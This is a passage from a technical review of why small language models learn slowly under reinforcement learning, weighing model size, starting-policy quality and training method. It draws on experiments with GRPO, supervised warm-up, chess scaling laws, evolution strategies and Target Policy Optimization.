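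Poor exploration could explain that correlation, so Razin and colleagues ran a second set of experiments without sampling. They used small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly, and gave some inputs a correct label that the pretrained model almost never chose. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly. This is the strongest evidence that a low success rate slows learning even without poor exploration, though the networks were small and the tasks far simpler than mathematical reasoning.

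Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, the training reward was 0.101 at the default learning rate and fell to between 0.012 and 0.053 at three higher ones. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute very little compared with the others. Raising the sampling temperature or rewarding more varied output did not help either.

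### Larger groups

Tan and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts on their 7-billion-parameter models. For a given number of training problems, groups of 32 had the lowest failure rate. For a given amount of compute, small groups did better when the budget was low and large groups did better when it was high.

Khatri and colleagues' finding that group size hardly mattered is compatible with this, because they kept the total number of rollouts fixed. Suppose a step has 512 rollouts and p = 0.01. Dividing them into 64 groups of eight gives about 4.9 useful groups on average, and dividing them into 16 groups of 32 gives about 4.4. When p is small, the number of useful groups is close to the total number of rollouts times p, whatever the group size, so larger groups help with rare successes mainly when they add rollouts.

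Adding rollouts helps, but it has limits. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 improved results in every setting. Even with 64, models that skipped reference-guided fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worse than those that had it.

### Dropping or replacing uninformative prompts

An approach that takes less compute is to train only on groups that provide a learning signal. One version drops the other groups from the batch so that their zeros don't dilute the average update. Another keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of useful groups. Khatri and colleagues found that the first version raised the fitted ceiling of their 8-billion-parameter model, as did permanently removing prompts that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

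Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find useful prompts. Their method generates four to eight rollouts for each prompt, then generates the rest of the group only if some succeed and others fail. It trained models two to six times faster than the standard algorithms, though a notice on their preprint qualifies this result.

Replacing prompts does not always help. When Mohri and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the model averaged 70.6% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.2% under ordinary GRPO. The model was already fairly good at mathematics, so a shortage of successes was probably not holding it back.

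For a very weak model, screening mostly shifts training toward easier prompts. At p = 0.01, finding one useful group of eight still takes about 1/p = 100 rollouts. Screening can also discard prompts that the model is about to solve. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) followed a fixed batch of hard prompts and found that only some soon produced a correct rollout. Beforehand, the rewards for all of them were zero, so a filter based on reward could not have identified the ones about to be solved.

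### Easier problems

In the extreme case, the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a path-finding puzzle. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the center to a chosen tip. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each.

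A simple variant of GRPO scored zero on this task, as did three methods designed for hard problems. Two of those three give credit for intermediate steps, and the other encourages at least one success among several attempts. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. Credit for intermediate steps did not help on the original task because this approach estimates a step's value by how often attempts succeed after it, and no attempts succeeded. Using a more capable model to make those estimates produced a signal, but training still failed.

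Replacing half of the data with puzzles of five branches and five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The mixture had to include the right kind of easier puzzle. When the easier puzzles had only two branches, the model often learned to check two branches and stop. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Mixing all the versions also worked, so it isn't necessary to know in advance which ones are useful.

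A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles went on to solve about 65% of the hard ones, so a starting success rate of zero did not mean that 1.5 billion parameters were too few. This is only one artificial task, though, and mathematics or programming may not divide into steps as easily.

Easy data can also be too uniform. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on small sets of generated problems. On counting problems, 100 examples of mixed difficulty gave a test accuracy of 44.2%, the same as 500 easy ones. Training on 100 easy examples lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 31.3% to 21.9%. On graph problems, the easy sets did better at every dataset size, partly because the model often ran out of tokens before finishing its answer when trained on the harder ones. Each result comes from a single seed, so the drop on counting problems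 may have been due to chance.

### Supervised warm-up

Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning raises p directly, without relying on the model to find a correct answer by chance. In Razin and colleagues' NarrativeQA experiment, it increased the final training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. With only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after a full warm-up.

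Warm-up may also prevent some of the instability that people associate with small models. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged without warm-up, and suggests this was because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its scores were low. Stability alone is not enough, though. Verma's last bug-fixing run was stable, but its best rewards still came from the same few tasks as before.

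### Why the mechanism fits all three explanations

Supporters of the size view can say that small models have a low p because they are small, and that this harms training by weakening the signal. The second explanation fits equally well, because p describes the starting policy and the formulas for useful groups and waiting times do not include the number of parameters. The third also fits, because practitioners choose the group size, the prompts and the warm-up, and because evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights, do not use this gradient.

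Slow learning in small models is therefore weak evidence for any one of the three. A better test would compare models of different sizes that have the same success rates on the same prompts. If size itself matters, the larger model should still learn faster.

A low starting success rate explains learning speed better than it explains limits on final performance. The learning signal gets stronger as the success rate p rises, so a low start by itself predicts a long delay and then rapid improvement. The delay looks like a limit only on problems where success is so rare that no run of practical length would ever produce a success.

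## The view that the starting policy matters more than the number of parameters

A low starting success rate can by itself explain why small models learn slowly. The starting-policy view applies the same explanation to final performance. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out what a model learned in pretraining, and larger models perform better at the end of training mainly because they learned more beforehand.

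In its weaker form, this view holds that size helps mostly by improving the starting policy, and that better data can improve it too. In its stronger form, it holds that size makes no further difference, so a small and a large model that start equally well would gain the same amount. Both forms imply that models of the same size can learn very differently.

Released models are poorly suited to testing this view, because their developers change size, data and training methods together and often disclose little about the data. The most useful experiments use small models that the researchers pretrained themselves.

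### Extra parameters against extra data

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints and ran GRPO from each one until performance stopped improving.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, reinforcement learning begun after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the headline scores come from the seeds that succeeded, so they show what an early checkpoint can achieve rather than its typical result.

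MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was harder. Reinforcement learning straight from the checkpoints still helped, but it scored well below the usual sequence. To try to close this gap, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning mixed in.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining compute | Gain on MATH from reinforcement learning |
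|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 50 | 1× | baseline |
| 4 billion | 50 billion | 12.5 | 4× | no larger |
| 1 billion | 60 billion | 60 | 1.2× | substantially larger |

The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. The extra data raised the gain substantially, and reinforcement learning alone then matched supervised fine-tuning. Adding data worked better than enlarging the model and, because pretraining compute grows with parameters times tokens, also took much less compute.

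This is good evidence for the weaker form of the view. It is hard to reconcile with any version that measures the starting policy by pass@1 alone, because the 4-billion-parameter model had the better pass@1 and gained nothing extra from it. The added data must have supplied something that pass@1 does not fully capture.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the larger model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter. A common rule for using pretraining compute efficiently is about 20. Keeping the amount of text fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of the number of parameters, but a developer would normally train a larger model on more text.

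The extra text was also unusually relevant, since more than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to problems in the style of MATH. The experiment therefore shows that preparing a model for a specific task can help more on that task than adding parameters, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of adding ordinary text.

The result also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. As with Tan and colleagues' law, a proportional measure could favor the larger model, which started with a lower failure rate.

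In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues trained OLMo2 1B with either 5 or 64 rollouts per prompt. The model learned more from each training problem with 64 rollouts, but both settings reached similar peak performance, even on problems that the model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. This supports the view that the starting policy affects the final score more than the strength of the training signal does, though only for one model and one kind of problem.

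### A scaling law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports a wider set of controlled runs in chess, using language models that read and write games as sequences of move tokens. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

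The reinforcement learning stage covered a narrower range of sizes, starting from 36 pretrained checkpoints at 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each size had checkpoints with widely different amounts of pretraining, so a well-trained small model could predict moves better than a briefly trained large one. This separates the effect of size from the effect of the starting policy's quality much better than a family of released models can.

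The best predictor of the final score was pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in games it has not seen. The law has three parts:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20)

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L)

g(N, T) = a + b · log₁₀ T + c · log₁₀ N

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. When C is 10²⁰ operations, the second term of the first equation is zero, so the predicted score depends only on the loss. Lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 then raises the predicted score from 0.14 to 0.24.

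The function g gives the slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Its coefficients vary a little with the data used in the fit. When the researchers refitted the function leaving out one model size at a time, ten times the pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and ten times the parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The straight line in log C approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so the law does not show where a run would level off. Only the runs at 20 million parameters lasted long enough to show this, so the fitted ceilings given earlier cover only that size.

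Within its range, the law predicted the scores of a run left out of the fit with a typical error of about 1 point, given that run's measured loss. The typical error was 4.8 points when the law was extended to a new size, with all the 680-million-parameter runs left out and their loss predicted from models of other sizes. Two extra runs at 410 million parameters finished 2 and 3 points above the law's prediction at the reference compute. These gaps may reflect a small benefit of size that the loss does not capture, but two runs are too few to establish it.

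Once the loss is known, size has only a modest effect in the formula, through the slope. This is close to the stronger form of the starting-policy view. However, the law is stated in terms of compute, not rollouts. Processing one rollout token takes about 10N operations, so a larger model gets fewer rollouts from the same compute budget.

If a model with 50 million parameters and one with 200 million have the same pretraining loss, the law predicts the same score for both at the reference compute. If their answers are also equally long, the larger model reaches that score with a quarter as many rollouts. Size could therefore make learning considerably faster per training example without improving it per unit of compute. This follows from the formula, and a direct test would need pairs of models with matching losses.

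The chess results also help explain the puzzle of the 4-billion-parameter model. Pretraining loss explained 98% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning at the reference compute, but only 70% of the variation just before reinforcement learning. A model's starting pass@1 evidently doesn't fully predict how well it can perform after training.

The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. Because all the checkpoints were the same size, the experiment confirms that pretraining matters but doesn't show whether the number of parameters also matters.

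### Models of the same size

If the starting policy matters this much, changing the pretraining data while keeping model size fixed should change how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested this with 150-million-parameter models. Their pretraining data included one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million word problems with solutions written as short programs. They then trained the models on GSM8K with Proximal Policy Optimization. The model pretrained on eight copies gained the most and reached the highest score.

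Differences between released models can be far larger. *Structure Over Scale* compares three base models with 8 billion parameters each. After reinforcement learning on a set of very hard mathematics problems, each model's best LoRA run scored 2.3% for Apertus, 2.7% for Llama 3.1 and 79.3% for Qwen 3.

*Structure Over Scale* proposes that the amount of pretraining explains the gap, since Qwen 3 had more than twice as much as either of the other models, but acknowledges that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and data mixture. The scores also combine what each model could do before fine-tuning with what it learned during it. A model that succeeds on 2% of problems gets a useful group of eight rollouts only about 15% of the time, so the two weaker models may have had little chance to learn from problems this hard.

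Llama also trained less stably in one comparison. On the easier MATH problems, three runs with an adapter called QuanTA finished at 26.6%, 0.8% and 21.9%, while three runs with LoRA finished between 27.3% and 34.3%. QuanTA trains fewer weights than LoRA but can spread its changes over many more directions in each weight matrix. Both sets of runs started from the same policy, so a weak start cannot by itself explain the collapse to 0.8%.

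*Distributional Clarity* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of similar size trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and includes their starting scores. One of the models, OctoThinker, is Llama 3.1 8B with additional pretraining on reasoning text. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 42.1% | 20.1 |
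| OctoThinker-8B | 14.3% | 27.8% | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.3% | 2.5 |

OctoThinker and Llama have the same architecture and number of parameters. OctoThinker started 4.5 points lower but gained more than five times as much, and neither size nor starting pass@1 easily explains this difference. However, Sun and colleagues used the instruct version of Llama, because the base version followed instructions too poorly, and trained it on a different set of problems. Either choice could explain part of the difference.

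After training, Qwen solved 90.9% of the AIME 2024 problems that OctoThinker solved at least once in 256 attempts, usually with a higher success rate. The models therefore differed at least as much in how reliably they solved problems as in which problems they could solve.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to how clearly a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. They give each answer a score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For every answer they then compute

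s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the scores of other answers of the same kind (right or wrong) and b is the average distance to those of the opposite kind. Suppose two right answers score 0.90 and 0.92 and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.72. For the answer at 0.90, a is 0.02 and b is 0.19, so s is 0.89. A value near 1 means clear separation, and a negative value means that the answer sits closer to the opposite group.

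Qwen had clearer separation than the other two models at both the start and end of training. But Sun and colleagues found that separation and accuracy rose together during training, so clearer separation could be a result of successful learning as well as a cause. They also trained with more weight on problems with poor separation, which raised the averages by 0.9 points for Qwen, 2.3 for OctoThinker and 1.0 for Llama. These gains suggest that separation has some influence, but they are small compared with the 14-point gap between Qwen and OctoThinker.

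Another explanation is that models differ in their habits of reasoning. According to a summary by Sun and colleagues, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns such as checking one's own answer as an important difference between model families. Fine-tuning a model on examples of these patterns closed part of the gap in later reinforcement learning. If a modest amount of fine-tuning can supply what a model lacked, then its number of parameters was not what limited it.

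These comparisons are strong evidence that size does not reliably predict how well models from different families learn. They do not show that size is unimportant within a family, where developers usually pretrain every model on similar data.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

The starting-policy view would be even stronger if reinforcement learning could only make a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally. The base model would then limit which problems the fine-tuned model could solve, and size could matter only by improving the base model.

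Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

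In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The distribution of success rates shows how both can happen. After training, there were more problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, but also more that it never solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's pass@k, since the metric scores only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning throughout. Guessing therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, although the check covers few problems.

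With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@1 after training stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. If pass@256 marks the limit set by the base model, the runs stopped far short of it, and something else must explain where they stopped. This weakens the idea that the base model is a ceiling in practice.

When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their 1-billion-parameter checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. In runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, that first stage raised pass@32 a lot, but reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the training questions has few new solutions left to find, so reinforcement learning only refines the ones it can already produce.

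That explanation does not easily account for Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, which also come from base models without separate supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues likewise saw pass@64 fall slightly near the end of training in a 150-million-parameter model without that stage. But its pretraining data contained millions of worked solutions to problems modeled on GSM8K, which may have had much the same effect as supervised fine-tuning. The same could be true of Qwen models, whose developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics data used in pretraining. The explanation would fit all three sets of results if it were revised to say that earlier exposure to solutions matters, whether or not it happens in a separate fine-tuning stage. None of these experiments tested this directly.

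The choice of k in pass@k accounts for some of the disagreement. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%. Pass@32 then rises from 28% to 97%, which looks like a new ability, but pass@1024 barely changes because it was already above 99.9%. A weak model solves many problems only about 1% of the time, so sharpening alone would raise its pass@32.

Pass@k falls when training makes some rare successes even rarer. If the success rate on another problem drops from 1% to 0.01%, pass@1024 drops from nearly 100% to about 10%, while pass@1 barely changes. In the earlier results from Cheng and colleagues, pass@1024 fell slightly for one model and nearly doubled for another, which suggests that the balance between these effects varies with the model and the task.

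For the chess models, the researchers estimated the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. The models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so that stage does not limit reinforcement learning to refining the most likely answers.

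In the chess experiments, pass@16 rose sharply early in training for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. The smallest model probably started with more puzzles that it solved too rarely to succeed in 16 attempts, so it had more room to improve on this measure. A larger gain in pass@k can therefore reflect a weak starting policy.

On balance, reinforcement learning seems to depend heavily on answers the base model already produces, including very rare ones. This supports the starting-policy view, but the base model only loosely constrains the outcome and does not determine how much of its potential a run will realize.

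### Size as a cause of the starting policy

A defender of the size view can accept most of this evidence and reply that a good start is one of the things that parameters provide. The chess study supports the reply. Its researchers fitted a standard formula to the pretraining loss:

L = 0.412 + A/N^0.401 + B/T^0.679

A and B are constants. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the second term by 60%, and increasing the number of tokens tenfold cuts the third by 79%. More text can therefore make up for fewer parameters, but only up to a point. As T grows, the third term approaches zero but the second doesn't change, so the loss of a model of a given size can't fall below a certain level.

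Combining this with the law for reinforcement learning gives a limit on the final score at the reference compute, and that limit rises with size. Size can therefore constrain the outcome even if it acts entirely through the starting policy. This is compatible with the weaker form of the view, and it means that evidence that pretraining matters does not necessarily count against the importance of size.

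The best model size also grows with the compute budget. According to the fitted exponents, with 100 times the pretraining compute, the best model is about 18 times larger. When the researchers calculated the best use of a combined budget for pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best model size again increased with the budget. Past a certain point, pretraining a small model for longer is a poor use of compute.

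However, the formula counts tokens and ignores their content. Bansal and colleagues improved a small model's results by adding text close to the target task. The limit for a small model may therefore be quite different on a narrow task than on chess positions or general text.

A second reply is that size changes what a model learns from the same data. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture, which included three sets of worked problems. Two sets had solutions written as code, each in a different style, and the third had solutions in ordinary language, so the style of a model's answer showed which set it resembled.

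During reinforcement learning, each model settled mostly on one style. The smaller model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's short programs within one pass through the training problems. The larger model ended up using mostly ordinary language and reached a higher final accuracy. At the start, it had used ordinary language least often and had answered more accurately in the TinyGSM style, so neither the frequency nor the accuracy of each style would have predicted the outcome.

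Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one relied on simpler code. If so, size affected the direction of learning in a way that the usual measures of the starting policy miss.

Their other runs make this harder to interpret, because the preferred style also differed between models of the same size. They pretrained two 150-million-parameter models on TinyGSM and a second set of code solutions, repeating the second set four times for one model and eight times for the other. Both models began fine-tuning with a similar mix of styles. The model with four repeats settled on TinyGSM's style, while the model with eight settled on the second set's style, even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and it finished with a lower score.

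A difference in pretraining data changed the result even though it was barely visible in the initial mix of styles. A similar hidden difference in starting policies could explain the contrast between the models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that contrast does not establish that size matters independently of the starting policy.

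## The view that small models are held back by the training method

Another way to separate the three explanations is to train the same small model with a different method. If it scores much higher, the original method was limiting its score. This would explain why larger models do better only if the usual methods limit small models more than large ones, in which case a better method would narrow the gap.

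TinyZero is a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training. Its developers wrote that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model "fails to learn reasoning". In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) quote this remark and argue that the limitation comes from reinforcement learning. They trained small models on the same kind of puzzle with an older method, evolution strategies.

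### How evolution strategies work

GRPO samples many answers from one model. Evolution strategies create many slightly different models and compare their scores. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Let each copy answer the training problems, always choosing the most likely next token, and record its average reward.
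3. Standardize these rewards across the copies, as GRPO does within a group, to give copy i a score Zᵢ.
4. Move the original weights toward the random changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The last step is

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate, and εᵢ is the random noise for copy i, whose weights are θ + σεᵢ. If the copies in which a certain weight went up tended to score better, that weight rises. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model.

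Evolution strategies use less memory because they don't need backpropagation, the calculation that traces an error back through the network. They are still a form of hill climbing. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when scores are not standardized, the update follows, on average, the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the reward averaged over nearby models.

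Evolution strategies produce about as many successes to learn from as GRPO does. Suppose a model solves 0.1% of problems and each of 30 copies answers 200 of them. About six of the 6,000 answers will be correct, the same as under GRPO with groups of 30. GRPO then makes the tokens in the six correct answers more likely, while evolution strategies shift all the weights toward the copies that produced them.

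Standardizing the scores also keeps the steps about the same length however little the rewards vary. The weights therefore keep moving when the signal is weak, although much of the movement is random. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives the expected length of this random movement as α√(dT/N), where d is the number of weights and T the number of iterations. For the paper's 4-billion-parameter model after 100 iterations, the formula gives about 87 and the measured change was 87.28, so nearly all of the movement was random. Under GRPO, the change was 1.00.

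### The Countdown results

In the Countdown task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 such problems and tested on 2,000 others, giving each method the same total number of training evaluations. They chose the best of four reinforcement learning settings separately for each model, but used one group of settings throughout for evolution strategies.

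The table gives accuracy in percent. The GRPO column has the better of two results, from groups of 8 and 30 rollouts.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
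| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The choice of method mattered. With evolution strategies, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter model did in its best reinforcement learning run. The smallest model, whose score had barely changed under PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or GRPO, reached 14.4% with evolution strategies.

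Accuracy still rises with size in both families, and the overall gap hardly closes. The Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters are 54.6 points apart under the best reinforcement learning and 52.4 under evolution strategies. For Llama, the gap between the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters widens from 36.8 to 44.4 points. The gap narrows most clearly between the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, from 22.6 to 6.3 points.

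These results support the claim that small models could have performed better than they did after reinforcement learning, but not the stronger claim that the training method explains most of the difference between small and large models. They also do not show that size explains the rest, because the large models were both larger and more accurate at the start.

The method can affect stability at a fixed size too. Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers, with four runs per setting. The standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 or 0.008 with evolution strategies, depending on the setting, and between 0.038 and 0.062 with GRPO. The task was very narrow, with two training prompts and eight test prompts.

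### Later comparisons of evolution strategies and GRPO

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained two of the same models on Countdown and reported very different results. The table compares the two studies, both of which used groups of 30 rollouts for GRPO.

| Model | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues |
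|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8% | 56.4% | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 37.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% |

GRPO outperformed evolution strategies with both models. It also led by 3 to 4 points on three mathematics benchmarks with Qwen. The results with Llama were closer, and evolution strategies scored higher on one of the three benchmarks.

Abdi and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of their GRPO implementations, hyperparameters or evaluation methods. They trained until accuracy leveled off and reported the highest validation score, which tends to overstate a method's performance. They also found that adding Qwen's chat template, the formatting the instruct model expects, improved the Countdown accuracy of evolution strategies at 1.5 billion parameters. No experiment isolates the reason for the much higher GRPO scores.

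The re-test weakens the case for evolution strategies but strengthens the broader argument that the training method holds small models back. Two research groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same task with nominally the same algorithm, and their results differed by 42 points. The choice of checkpoint alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The higher score is about what Qiu and colleagues got from reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model. The re-test did not include the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a better GRPO run would have improved that model as well.

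The advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO was also smaller when Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Countdown accuracy rose from 20.5% to 78.6% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO.

Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, using equal compute, on GSM8K, where the models already did well. At 1.5 billion parameters, pass@1 rose from 70.3% to 78.1% with GRPO but only to 73.2% with evolution strategies. At 7 billion, it rose by half a point with GRPO and fell by almost a point with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies did better on pass@32, averaged over several benchmarks, for all four models in the study. They seem to preserve a wider range of solutions, but their single answers are not generally more accurate than GRPO's.

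Evolution strategies also have problems that depend on model size. Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 8, 16, 32 or 64 copies. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training reward by 0.035 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.005 at 1.5 billion and 0.003 at 3 billion. With only 8 copies, the smallest model's reward fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300.

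Ba and colleagues suggest that a larger model contains more small groups of weights that could improve performance on the task, so a random change is more likely to help. If so, size makes a model easier to train even without token-level reinforcement learning. But the smallest model also had by far the lowest reward, so its weak starting policy could be responsible.

The large random changes may damage abilities that the model isn't being trained on. Abdi and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10% as training with evolution strategies continued on Countdown, but stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Ba and colleagues saw little loss of other abilities, so the damage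 probably depends on the task and the length of training.

### Target Policy Optimization

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) can also help small models. It keeps GRPO's way of sampling answers and changes only what happens after the answers receive their rewards.

For each prompt, the method takes the probabilities that the policy assigned to the sampled answers and rescales them to add up to 1. It then calculates a target share for each answer:

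qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(uᵢ) / Σ pⱼ · exp(uⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the answer's current share and uᵢ is its standardized reward, which equals its GRPO advantage. Training then adjusts the model to match these targets, and the update shrinks to zero as the model approaches them.

Suppose a group has 16 equally likely answers and only one is correct. The standardized rewards are 3.87 for the correct answer and −0.26 for each of the others. This raises the correct answer's target share from 6% to 81%.

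This approach also weights easy and hard problems differently. Kaddour calculated the exact size of the update for a simple policy with ten possible answers. Under GRPO, a problem with a 10% success rate gets 11% as much weight as one with a 90% success rate, compared with 76% under Target Policy Optimization. This could matter more for small models, since most problems are hard for a weak model.

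Kaddour compared GRPO with a new method, Target Policy Optimization, on graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors. With Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO's training score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while Target Policy Optimization reached about 0.96. With DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, GRPO reached about 0.81 and Target Policy Optimization again reached about 0.96. On GSM8K, both methods finished at around 85% to 87%, though Target Policy Optimization learned faster at first.

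The 1.7-billion-parameter model was evidently large enough to learn graph coloring, so the model's size did not cause GRPO's failure there. The distilled model's success with GRPO shows that a different starting policy can also solve the problem at about the same size. Like GRPO, Target Policy Optimization still depends on the policy succeeding some of the time.

GRPO might have worked with another setting, since both methods used the same learning rate of 1e-5. Kaddour's own tests on a tiny network show how sensitive GRPO can be to its settings. The network had to reverse a short sequence and received a reward only for a perfect answer. GRPO's final error was 37.6% when it trained on each batch twice, but 1.1% when it trained on each batch 16 times. Target Policy Optimization's error stayed below 2.3% throughout.

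In the same task, ignoring groups with equal rewards raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Khatri and colleagues found the opposite at 8 billion parameters. Kaddour suggests that when training reuses a batch, these groups help by pulling the policy back toward its earlier state. Advice about a training recipe may therefore not apply even to another version of the same algorithm.

Kaddour tested Target Policy Optimization on no language model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so the evidence does not show whether the method narrows the gap between small and large models.

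### Implementation failures in very small models

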